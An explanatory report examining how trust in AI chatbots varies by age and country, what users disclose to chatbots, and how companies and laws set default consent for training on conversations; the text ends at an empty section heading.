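To test whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human, the researchers changed it in two ways. The first change gave it a human emoji, a name such as Alex, a casual writing style and replies that varied in speed and length. The second made it show warmth and empathy, ask friendly questions and adapt to the user. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot with both changes, one of them or neither.

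People who chatted with the version that had both changes rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people who chatted with the plain version, and they wrote more messages to it. But both groups sent the chatbot almost exactly the same number of points. The experiment was big enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Participants didn't find the humanlike chatbot more competent or intelligent, and the researchers suggest that this is why they didn't trust it more.

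The average hides some differences between countries. The combined changes made the chatbot seem more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but had no clear effect on that rating in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's *reported* trust and made them keener to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the humanlike style without the warm manner reduced reported trust and made people less keen to use it again.

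These national results are weak evidence, and the researchers call them exploratory. Only about 100 people in each country interacted with each version, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but not one much smaller. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those would look significant by chance alone.

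The points that people sent don't provide a ranking of countries by trust, because a point was worth a different amount of money in each country. The researchers also excluded about 1,200 people, a third of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Careless answers on that scale could distort any online survey that doesn't check for them.

### Trusting a machine and repaying its trust

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Most played a trust game in which the first player can stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Handing over the decision earns the first player more points on average if the second player is more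 than 43 percent likely to choose 70 points each.

Each participant played once, as first or second player, with either a person or an AI system. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

| Choice | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First player trusts a person | 68 | 74 |
| First player trusts an AI system | 79 | 78 |
| Second player repays a person's trust | 66 | 75 |
| Second player repays an AI system's trust | 56 | 34 |

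Only the first player takes a risk, so only that player's choice measures trust, and first players took the risk at almost the same rate in both countries. With about 100 first players per country facing an AI system, the margin of error for the difference is about 11 percentage points, so a modest gap could still exist. But four in five first players in Japan took the risk, a share higher than surveys would suggest. Even in 2022, before the sharp fall in Japan, fewer than half of respondents there told the Melbourne and KPMG researchers that they were willing to rely on AI.

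The countries differed clearly in how the second player behaved. Americans were less than half as likely to repay an AI system as to repay a person, while the smaller drop in Japan could have been chance. Japanese people who took all the points from an AI system also felt more guilty about it, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. These are differences in how people treat machines, and someone who feels bad about cheating a chatbot could still doubt what it says about medicines.

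The players' age made no systematic difference to how they treated people or AI systems. But the Japanese part of the experiment took place in mid-2021, before ChatGPT's release. The researchers also told participants that the AI was being developed to care about outcomes in a similar way to people, and nobody benefited from the points the AI system earned. People might treat a company's chatbot differently if they knew the company kept the winnings.

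By contrast, an earlier experiment by de Melo and Terada (2019), *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that participants from both Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with humans. Giving the machine a virtual face of a suitable ethnicity reduced this bias in both groups. Karpus and colleagues had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a bias of the size they observed in Japan, so the Japanese may still be biased against machines, but less so than Americans.

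Experiments like these also need to measure cooperation with humans, because people in some countries cooperate more with everyone. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, tested more than 50,000 people in 125 nationally representative samples and found that people in richer countries cooperate more with strangers. In surveys, however, people in richer countries trust AI less, so their wariness of it is probably not just a general reluctance to depend on others.

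### The same people in two languages

Part of the apparent difference between nations may come from language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions (for example, the capital of Kiribati) and only the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did half of the questions in English and half in the other language.

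When the reply sounded certain, participants relied on it 79 percent of the time in Japanese, 66 percent in English, 62 percent in German and 55 percent in French. The Japanese speakers also relied on hesitant replies more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues think this is because Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" so often that the phrases signal less doubt. The same people took part in both languages, so a difference in how trusting they were can't explain the result.

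The researchers combined these rates with how often AI models are wrong when they sound certain. For GPT-4o this was about 11 percent of the time in English and 15 percent in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives a rough chance that a person relies on a wrong but confident answer:

- English: 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5 percent
- Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12 percent

Users may be more exposed to AI errors in Japanese than in English, even though people in Japan are among the least likely in the world to say they trust AI. Newer models make different mistakes, and the calculation assumes that people rely on confident answers equally, whether they are right or wrong. Bilingual people who take online studies are also not typical of people in Japan. But the result shows that people who report low trust in AI don't necessarily use it carefully.

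### Age, country and following advice

The largest of these experiments on advice found almost no effect of age. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and Sweden. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a plane belonged to their own military or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer, which they did 23 percent of the time.

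Older people were slightly less likely than younger people to change their answer after hearing from the AI system. The effect was less than 0.05 percentage points per year of age, so people 50 years apart would differ by less than 2.5 points, whereas the Melbourne and KPMG study found a 13-point age gap in trust. This suggests that little of the age gap in surveys carries over to behaviour, at least for a task that hardly anyone knows well.

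Differences between countries were also limited. Country, age, education and the other factors in the researchers' model together accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in who switched after AI advice. Because each decision to switch is a yes or a no and involves a lot of chance, this still allows some real gaps. But even if all of that 1.5 percent came from China and Japan, the two countries could have differed by no more than about 22 points. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 40 points separate them. Since other factors did matter, such as the difficulty of the task, the gap in behaviour was probably much smaller than 22 points. (The Chinese and Russian samples included only people in cities.)

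Familiarity with AI mattered more than age. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to it into one score. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest score, rose to 25 percent for those with a little background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people recognize its limits as they learn more.

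The experiment shows that older and younger people defer to AI about equally often. It doesn't show which group is better at rejecting wrong advice, because its main measure counts switches after good and bad advice together.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also compares age groups directly, using moral dilemmas. It found no significant difference in trust in AI between 56 younger and 74 older adults, although 84 percent of the younger group and only 12 percent of the older group had used a language model. This is further evidence against a simple link between experience and trust. But a sample this small would usually miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation, and the 13-point age gap in the Melbourne study is only about a third of a standard deviation. The older participants were also more confident in their own judgments about the dilemmas,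 which might make them harder to sway, for better or worse.

Knowing the task well protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

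| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

The three groups of radiologists did equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a test with only correct advice would have made experience look unimportant. When the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Experienced doctors tend to be older, but they benefit from their years of reading mammograms rather than from their age, and that experience wouldn't protect them from bad advice on an unrelated subject such as tax.

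The same may apply to patients. A man who has taken a blood thinner for 20 years may notice a wrong answer about it that his granddaughter would accept, even if she uses chatbots every day and he has never used one.

Training may help people who lack that kind of experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The study attributes the difference to education in decision-making and in AI. But the academy selects its students carefully, so some may have been better at questioning a machine before they arrived.

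## Who tells AI assistants personal things

Americans under 30 are ten times as likely as those aged 65 and over to have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Part of that gap exists because fewer older people use chatbots. Among people who use them, needing support and having no one to talk to seem to explain disclosure at least as well as trust does, though few studies have measured trust and disclosure in the same people.

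### Trust or need

One view is that disclosure follows trust. Someone who knows a secret can do harm with it, so people wait to share one until they have reason to think it is safe. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) describes social penetration theory, in which two people take turns opening up and say more intimate things as trust builds over repeated meetings. Under this theory, the man on the blood thinner would start by talking about headache tablets, and would mention how much he drinks only after many conversations that he had no reason to regret.

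Some research on chatbots fits this account. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* cites work in which users trusted a chatbot more and told it more when it shared things about itself. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study of 18 users of the companion app Replika in which disclosure deepened as trust grew.

The other view is that people disclose because they need help and a chatbot is the easiest place to get it. The man has to name his blood thinner to get a useful answer, whether or not he trusts the company. The chatbot is cheap and available at two in the morning, and he can use it without another person judging him. He might even tell it about drinking that he hides from his doctor, because he fears embarrassment more than a data leak.

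If people need to trust an AI system before they tell it personal things, we would expect those who trust AI more to disclose more, and their early conversations to contain little that is personal. If need matters more than trust, we would expect people to disclose most when they have a problem they can't easily take elsewhere, even to systems they distrust.

Trust could also affect which AI systems people confide in, rather than whether they confide at all. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, one participant used Claude for almost all of this because of its maker's reputation for protecting data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which people who ran a language model on their own computer shared most kinds of personal data more often than other chatbot users. They presumably felt more in control of the data, but people who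 run their own model may also use AI for more personal things.

### The privacy paradox

People who say they value privacy often give away personal information anyway, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) had clear reservations about chatbots and privacy, but 47 percent had used ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, 35 percent for personal finances and 27 percent for mental health support.

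Figures like these don't prove that anyone is inconsistent. If 60 percent of a sample worried about privacy and 47 percent asked about health, as few as 7 percent might have done both. Someone worried about privacy can also ask whether ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners without saying that he takes them.

People who share despite their worries may do so partly out of ignorance. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, cite research finding that most users wrongly assume a disclosure stays within the chat where they made it. But ignorance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who knew a lot about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more cautious. Someone who can't afford a therapist may understand the risk and take it anyway, because the help is immediate and the harm may never happen.

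Many people consult chatbots about serious problems but also check the answers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,163 American users of language models. Forty-nine percent said the models had played a role in managing a medical condition, and 29 percent said the same of a major financial decision. Two-thirds said they checked the models' accuracy against other kinds of sources.

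Convenience as a reason for sharing information with AI is easiest to see at work. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 48 percent of employees had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into public AI tools. Most employees who used AI at work chose free public tools over ones from their employer, and only two in five said their workplace had a policy on generative AI. These employees didn't necessarily trust the tools. They saved time and had little to lose unless their employer found out, since a leak of customer records would mostly harm the customers and the employer.

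### Does it matter whether a human is listening?

The best-known test of the "no judge" idea used an animated interviewer on a screen. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes recruiting 239 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist. The interviewer began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about symptoms such as trouble sleeping. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer program controlled the interviewer. They told the others that a woman in the next room was watching, listening and choosing the responses. In both groups, a program actually ran some of the interviews and a human operator ran the rest.

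Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about how they had felt and how they presented themselves.

| Average score | Believed a computer was in control | Believed a human was in control |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 |
| Effort to make a good impression | 56.3 | 59.8 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid and tried less hard to look good. Who really controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score, so the belief mattered and the quality of the conversation didn't. Both effects were modest, at between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. (The paper gives 0.75 for fear of being judged, but its own averages and standard errors imply about half that.)

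The researchers analysed at most 145 of the 239 people. They excluded, among others, everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had been in control, so the two groups may have differed in more than what the researchers had told them. The questionnaires also recorded how comfortable people felt, which isn't the same as what they revealed. However, a related paper by Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing, according to USC Today, their university's news site.

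Older research found a similar pattern with plain computer forms. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which people disclosed more to a computer than by traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. That pattern fits an explanation based on shame better than one based on trust, because a form has no personality to trust.

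The effect depends on believing that nobody is watching. One participant who expected a human listener complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A chatbot user who thought company staff might read his messages could feel the same. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that companies have broad access to these conversations, and that the confidentiality laws for licensed clinicians don't apply to chatbots. Users who feel safe are therefore partly mistaken.

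Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) randomly assigned participants to talk about either their feelings or plain facts, and to believe that their partner was either a chatbot or a person, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Talking about feelings helped participants more than talking about facts, and it helped as much when they thought they were talking to a chatbot as when they thought they were talking to a person. This gives people a reason to return to a chatbot that is unrelated to data protection. With only 98 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two of less than half a standard deviation. It also compared how people felt afterwards, so it can't show whether they would reveal more to a chatbot.

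People may raise much the same subjects with a machine as with a person. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) combined three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* reports that comparisons of this kind have found no significant difference in the topics people chose. But the questions were scripted and already about subjects such as money and relationships, so participants had limited choice of topic.

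*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) tested over two sessions whether people disclose more to a chatbot that seems familiar than to one that seems like a stranger, as they should if trust grows with acquaintance. Familiarity sometimes helped but did not consistently increase disclosure. Some participants were more willing to open up when the chatbot seemed capable of real feelings, while others preferred an obviously artificial one because it couldn't judge them. Averaging the two groups together would show little effect even if each reacted strongly.

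A Japanese survey allows a rough comparison of the two views. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, analysed answers from 2,400 users of generative AI in 2025. One reason some chose for using AI was that it isn't human, so they needn't worry what it thinks. Others felt that AI reasoned much as they did, which Shibuya treats as a basis for trust. The table shows how many in each group had consulted AI about something they could not tell other people.

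| Group | Number of users | Had confided in AI, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,986 | 8.9 |
| AI reasons as I do | 262 | 16.8 |
| AI is not human | 91 | 40.7 |
| Both | 61 | 52.5 |

Confiding in AI is much more strongly linked to citing the absence of a human judge than to a feeling of similarity. However, only 152 people chose the absence of a judge as a reason, and about a quarter of the 289 people who had confided in AI were among them. The other three-quarters had some other motive, or didn't think of their motive in those terms. Confiding could also be what leads people to value the absence of a judge, since someone who has never told a chatbot anything embarrassing has little reason to be glad that it can't judge.

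### What people type into ChatGPT

Conversation logs record what people shared, so researchers don't have to rely on their memories. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 35 percent of conversations contained personal data. The share was over half for conversations about mental health, and people also revealed more when they treated ChatGPT as a companion. The mental health result fits the view that people share what the problem requires, and the companion result fits the view that they open up within a relationship.

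Another log study can test whether trust has to build before people disclose personal things. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5 percent contained personal information, most often about work or education, daily habits or mood. The median user first disclosed something within the first 14 percent of their messages, or by the 56th message for someone who sent 400. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52 percent of their personal messages.

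Personal messages were spread almost evenly across users' chat histories. If people needed time to trust ChatGPT, most of these messages should have come in the second half. Trust could still explain why people shared personal things if they already trusted ChatGPT when they signed up, or if their later messages were more intimate, since the study counted a job title and a confession alike. The volunteers had also agreed to give researchers their whole chat history, which very private people would not do.

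People also reveal things without deciding to. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated facts such as their age, sex or religion, then had a language model guess the users' traits from the remaining messages. It identified 95 percent of the Indian users as living in India and 89 percent of the men as men, but it also misidentified half of the women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Neither trust nor need explains this kind of disclosure, because the users did not know they were making it.

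### Age

Pew's February 2026 survey shows how much of the age gap comes from differences in who uses chatbots at all. Each figure in this table's columns for users is the share of all adults in Gottfried and colleagues divided by the share who use chatbots.

| Age | Use chatbots, % | Emotional support, % of all adults | Emotional support, % of users | Medical advice, % of all adults | Medical advice, % of users |
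|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66 | 20 | 30 | 27 | 41 |
| 30–49 | 61 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 41 |
| 50–64 | 42 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 23 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 48 |

Fewer older people than younger people have asked an AI assistant for medical advice, but only because fewer of them use one. Among users, the oldest are at least as likely as the youngest to have asked.

For emotional support, the gap has two parts of similar size. Under-30s are about 2.9 times as likely to use chatbots, and those who do are about 3.5 times as likely to seek emotional support from them. Multiplied together, these make the tenfold difference. If older people used chatbots as much as under-30s do, and sought support as often as today's older users, about 6 percent of them would have done so, compared with 20 percent of under-30s. (Because Pew rounds to whole numbers, the 9 percent for the oldest users could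 be anything from 6 to 11.)

Older users are less likely than younger ones to ask chatbots for emotional support, but no less likely to ask medical questions. A general distrust of chatbots should reduce both. Older people tend to have more medical problems, which easily explains the medical figures. The reason young people seek more emotional support is less clear. They might have more emotional worries, fewer people to tell or less embarrassment about asking, and Pew's questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

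This is weaker evidence against trust than it looks, because only about a quarter of people aged 65 and over use chatbots, and they may be the ones who trust them most. If the other three-quarters started using chatbots, they might tell them much less. Asking for medical advice also doesn't always mean disclosing anything about oneself, since a woman can ask about the side effects of a drug her neighbour takes.

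Researchers can see from logs whether people mention their own health. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to look for health information in the histories of 1,057 of the volunteers from the four countries. Their definition was so broad that about two-thirds of the flagged conversations contained only or mainly details such as an exercise routine or the user's age, given as context. The last column counts only conversations that were mainly about matters such as symptoms, stigmatised conditions or a named clinic.

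| Age | Number of users | Any health information, % of conversations | Symptoms, conditions or care, % of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 18 | 6 |
| 25–34 | 424 | 23 | 8 |
| 35–44 | 185 | 25 | 10 |
| 45–54 | 50 | 22 | 7 |

The youngest adults disclosed health information least often, although younger people generally report more trust in AI. This again suggests that people share the information their problems require. But the differences are small, and a few talkative users could shift the figure for the 50 people aged 45 to 54.

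Hardly any log data exist for older people. Only nine of the 1,057 users were 55 or over, and one of those was over 64. Zaman and Hoque mention earlier work suggesting that older adults tend to mix details of their physical limits with accounts of caring for others. A single question from an older user could therefore be quite revealing, but nine people are too few to show how common this is. Shibuya also found too few people aged 60 and over in the relevant groups to draw firm conclusions about them.

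In Japan, younger users seem to confide more. Among those who had given neither of the two reasons Shibuya studied, 13.3 percent of people aged 18 to 29 had told AI something they couldn't tell others, compared with 8.9 percent of all ages. Shibuya suggests that young people are tired of being judged on social media. If so, they may keep the habit as they get older or lose it once they care less about what others think, and a single survey can't show which.

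### Country

How far people trust companies with their data varies widely by country. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 74 percent of Indians and 26 percent of French people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal information.

The gap between the two populations as a whole is probably smaller. Ipsos describes its Indian respondents as affluent and online, and some of them may agree with survey statements out of habit. If the 42 percent of Indian respondents who may have done this were excluded, 55 percent of the rest would trust these companies, which is still about twice the French figure, even without correcting that figure for the same habit.

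No log study seems to have compared how much Indians and French people tell chatbots, and the four-country logs give little evidence that trust and disclosure go together. Health information appeared in 33 percent of Brazilian conversations, 19 percent of Indian ones and 18 percent of Nigerian and Pakistani ones. Under the narrower definition, which excludes background details and fitness routines, the rate was 12 percent in Brazil and about 6 percent in each of the other countries. Yet in the Melbourne and KPMG study, Brazilians were less willing to trust AI than Nigerians or Indians.

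Zaman and Hoque suggest that Brazilians turn to ChatGPT because of long waits for public healthcare. But they also describe doctor shortages and high medical costs in all four countries, so the same need should have raised disclosure in Nigeria and India too. They attribute lower disclosure in Pakistan to a custom of keeping health matters within the family, although Pakistan's rate is almost the same as Nigeria's and India's, and only Brazil's stands out.

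The differences between countries may have more ordinary explanations. Women disclosed health information in 27 percent of conversations and men in 18 percent, so a sample with more women would have a higher rate, though not as high as Brazil's 33 percent. Brazilians may also use ChatGPT more for personal matters and less for work. Among messages containing personal information, 17 percent of Brazilian ones concerned mood or state of mind, compared with 5 to 10 percent elsewhere. The language model used to find health information worked in Portuguese and Hindi but not in Nigerian languages such as Hausa, which may have lowered Nigeria's figure.

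Experiments could avoid most of these problems, but cross-national ones on disclosure to AI are hard to find. Researchers could repeat the animated interview in several countries, again randomly varying whether people believe a human is listening. If shame holds people back, that belief should matter most where depression or heavy drinking carries the most stigma. Researchers could also randomly vary whether a company or a public hospital stores the answers, to measure how much trust in each institution changes what people are willing to say.

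## What consent settings should assume about users

A chatbot company chooses a consent default, the data-sharing setting that applies if a user does nothing. This setting determines whether the company may train its models on what the user types. Any default will be wrong for some people, and differences in trust between age groups and countries are a poor way to predict which people.

Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users want to share their chats for training, 300 don't, and 500 leave the setting alone. If sharing is off by default (opt-in), 200 people share. If it is on by default (opt-out), 700 do, even though users' opinions are the same.

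### How strong defaults are

In this example, the default changes the result by 50 percentage points, which equals the percentage of people who leave the setting alone. Real effects are usually smaller. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, people chose an option about 27 points more often when it was the default. If 270 of the 1,000 chatbot users left the setting alone and the others divided as before, 292 would share under opt-in and 562 under opt-out.

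The effect of defaults varied a great deal across the 58 comparisons. The default clearly increased uptake in 46 of them, had no clear effect in ten and reduced uptake in two. Defaults worked best for consumer choices, which chatbot settings resemble, so they may have an above-average effect on chatbot settings. The big AI companies' policy pages don't give the share of users who change the setting.

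People may stay with a default because changing it takes effort, because they see it as what they already have, or because they take it as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where a default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. They found no link for effort, but few of the studies they reviewed made switching much harder. They also cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

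A permissive default could have the most effect where people trust AI companies most. Someone who trusts the company may take the default as a recommendation and leave it on, even if he would have said no when asked. A more suspicious user may look for the switch to turn it off. If so, the company would collect the most unwanted data from its most trusting users, though this still needs testing with real chatbot settings.

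*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found, in four experiments and four pilot studies, that defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. A man asking a chatbot at two in the morning whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner will probably dismiss a question about data as fast as he can. He might choose differently if asked the next day.

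### What the companies do in late 2026

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The table shows the defaults at four companies.

| Company | Adults | Minors | Regional differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On for personal accounts | On for teenagers linked to a parent's account; the parent can turn it off | May ask for identity documents to check age in some regions |
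| Anthropic | On unless the user opts out | Consumer terms restrict Claude to adults | No regional difference in the training setting |
| Google | On for text chats; off for audio and live video | Not on by default under 18; unavailable under 13 | No supervised accounts for children in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK |
| Meta | On | Public posts by under-18s in the EU excluded | Right to object in the EU and UK; chats influence ads in most other regions |

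A company may still use some conversations after a user turns training off. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, if a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. So if the man on the blood thinner turned training off and then rated a wrong answer about his tablets, OpenAI could still train on everything he had typed in that chat. If Anthropic's safety filters flag a conversation, the company may use it to improve its safety models despite the opt-out, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

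Users also lose more features by opting out of training with some companies than with others. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their chat history. At Google, the same switch controls both training and saved activity, and turning it off disconnects Gemini from services such as Gmail, Maps and Photos. Someone may leave it on just to get help with her email, so Google can't tell from the setting how she feels about training.

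Anthropic came closest to forcing a choice. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* reports that Anthropic set a deadline in autumn 2025, after which existing Claude users had to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. But users who objected still had to opt out, so the choice wasn't presented neutrally.

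OpenAI seems to have changed its default for training on teenagers' chats. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier help page, lists training as off by default, while the newer *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists it as on. The teenager can't change the setting while the accounts are linked, so OpenAI may use the chats unless a parent turns it off. Google has been more cautious. Under its March 2025 notice, under-18s had to turn on saved activity themselves, and its current help page still gives "on" as the default only for adults.

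Meta's rules depend most on where people live. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train AI on EU users' chats with Meta AI and on adults' public posts, and offered a form for objecting to the use of public data. It explicitly excluded under-18s' public posts, but not their chats. In December 2025, Meta began using AI chats to choose the content and ads people see in most regions, though it says it doesn't base ads on topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation (Meta, 2025). *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) found that Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of this change and gave users elsewhere no way to opt out. Under terms Meta has since introduced, people in the EU and UK can object to some uses of their data "for now", according to *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*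 (Cole, 2026).

### What the law requires

Companies can't choose their defaults entirely freely. Four large jurisdictions have quite different rules on consent.

| Jurisdiction | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Consent through a clear action, or another legal basis such as the company's legitimate interests | Where a service relies on consent, a parent must give it below 16, or below a national limit that can be as low as 13 |
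| India | Consent through a clear action, or one of a short list of permitted uses | Parental consent under 18; restrictions on tracking and targeted advertising |
| China | Consent or another listed basis; separate consent for sensitive information | Parental consent under 14 |
| United States | No general federal consent rule; state laws vary and often rely on opting out | Parental consent under 13 |

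A 15-year-old can consent to data collection without a parent's approval in the United States and China, but not in India. In the EU, it depends on the country.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't count silence or a pre-ticked box as consent, but chatbots there still train on conversations by default because companies can use a legal basis other than consent. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* cites "legitimate interests" for using chats to improve its models, and Google asks for consent only for certain features, including the use of voice recordings for training. A company that relies on legitimate interests must weigh them against users' rights and let people object, which in practice permits a form of opt-out.

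India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equally broad alternative to consent. However, the rules the government published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months before the main duties applied. China's Personal Information Protection Law doesn't have a general legitimate-interests basis either. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 accepts that chatbots may train on what users type, but requires an easy way to refuse, for example a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. (ChatGPT's setting would pass, at three clicks on the web.)

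In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers only children under 13. For adults, regulators rely largely on state laws and general powers against unfair or deceptive practices. According to Naidu, 36 civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to use those powers to suspend Meta's use of AI chats for advertising.

Consent rules don't match public trust in AI companies. Indians report far more trust in these companies than Americans do, but Indian law protects teenagers more strictly. A company that based its default consent settings on opinion polls could easily break the law in the countries where people trust it most.

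### Three ways to set the default

One option is to leave training off for everybody until they turn it on. The best argument for this is that unwanted sharing is harder to reverse than a missed opportunity to share. A user who is happy to contribute can opt in later, but if the company has already trained a model on a user's chats, opting out won't remove them from it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) says that, for chatbots generally, opting out takes about a minute but doesn't erase anything people have already shared.

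Suppose that a share *p* of passive users would agree to training if they thought about it, and that one unwanted case of sharing does as much harm as *k* missed ones. Opt-out then does less harm than opt-in only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This means more than half of passive users would have to be willing if the two mistakes are equally bad, and more than three-quarters if unwanted sharing is three times as bad.

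Another option is to set the default according to a person's age or country. Supporters can argue that a uniform default imposes the caution of some groups on everyone else. If most people in a country are glad to help improve a chatbot that works badly in their language, a protective default makes most of them search through a menu to opt in. Nearly everyone already accepts different rules for children, and national laws force companies to vary their settings by country.

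The remaining option is to have no default and make everyone choose before they can continue. The company would then learn what the 500 silent users want. If they divided like the 500 who had already chosen, 400 people in all would share, which is double the opt-in figure and well below the opt-out figure. But people in a hurry may press whichever button dismisses the question, and their answers would be weak evidence of what they want. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with forced choice, so their 27-point average doesn't show how it would perform.

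### Does fitting defaults to groups work?

Ipsos found that 74 percent of respondents in India and 26 percent in France trust companies' handling of personal data. A rough test is to assume, generously, that everyone who trusts the companies would agree to training and everyone else would refuse. Among 100 passive users from each country, turning training off for everybody would then be wrong for 74 Indians and 26 French people, or 100 of the 200. Turning it on in India and off in France would be wrong for 26 people in each country, or 52 in all.

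That is a real improvement, but much of it depends on the Indian figure being accurate. Correcting for respondents' habit of agreeing lowers that figure to about 55 percent. The fitted defaults would then be wrong for 71 people and the protective one for 81. Even with the original figure, the permissive default in India would override 26 refusals so that 74 people don't have to change their settings. If unwanted sharing is three times as bad as missed sharing, the permissive default has a harm score of 78 and the protective default 74, which makes the protective default slightly better.

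Age groups differ much less than India and France, which are an extreme pair. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 51 percent of the youngest group and 38 percent of the oldest were willing to trust AI. If we again treat trust as agreement, switching training on for 100 young users and off for 100 older ones would be wrong for 87 of them, while switching it off for all 200 would be wrong for 89. Sorting all its users by age would therefore help a company get the setting right for only two more people in every 200.

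However, people can trust a company without consenting to a particular use of their data. Ipsos asked whether companies would protect people's data. The man on the blood thinner may trust a company to protect his medical questions from hackers but not want it to train a model on them. Companies also find new uses for data. People who trusted Meta AI with their questions in early 2025 hadn't thereby agreed to let those questions influence the ads they would see a year later.

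So the defensible reasons to vary a default by country are legal ones.

### Checking ages

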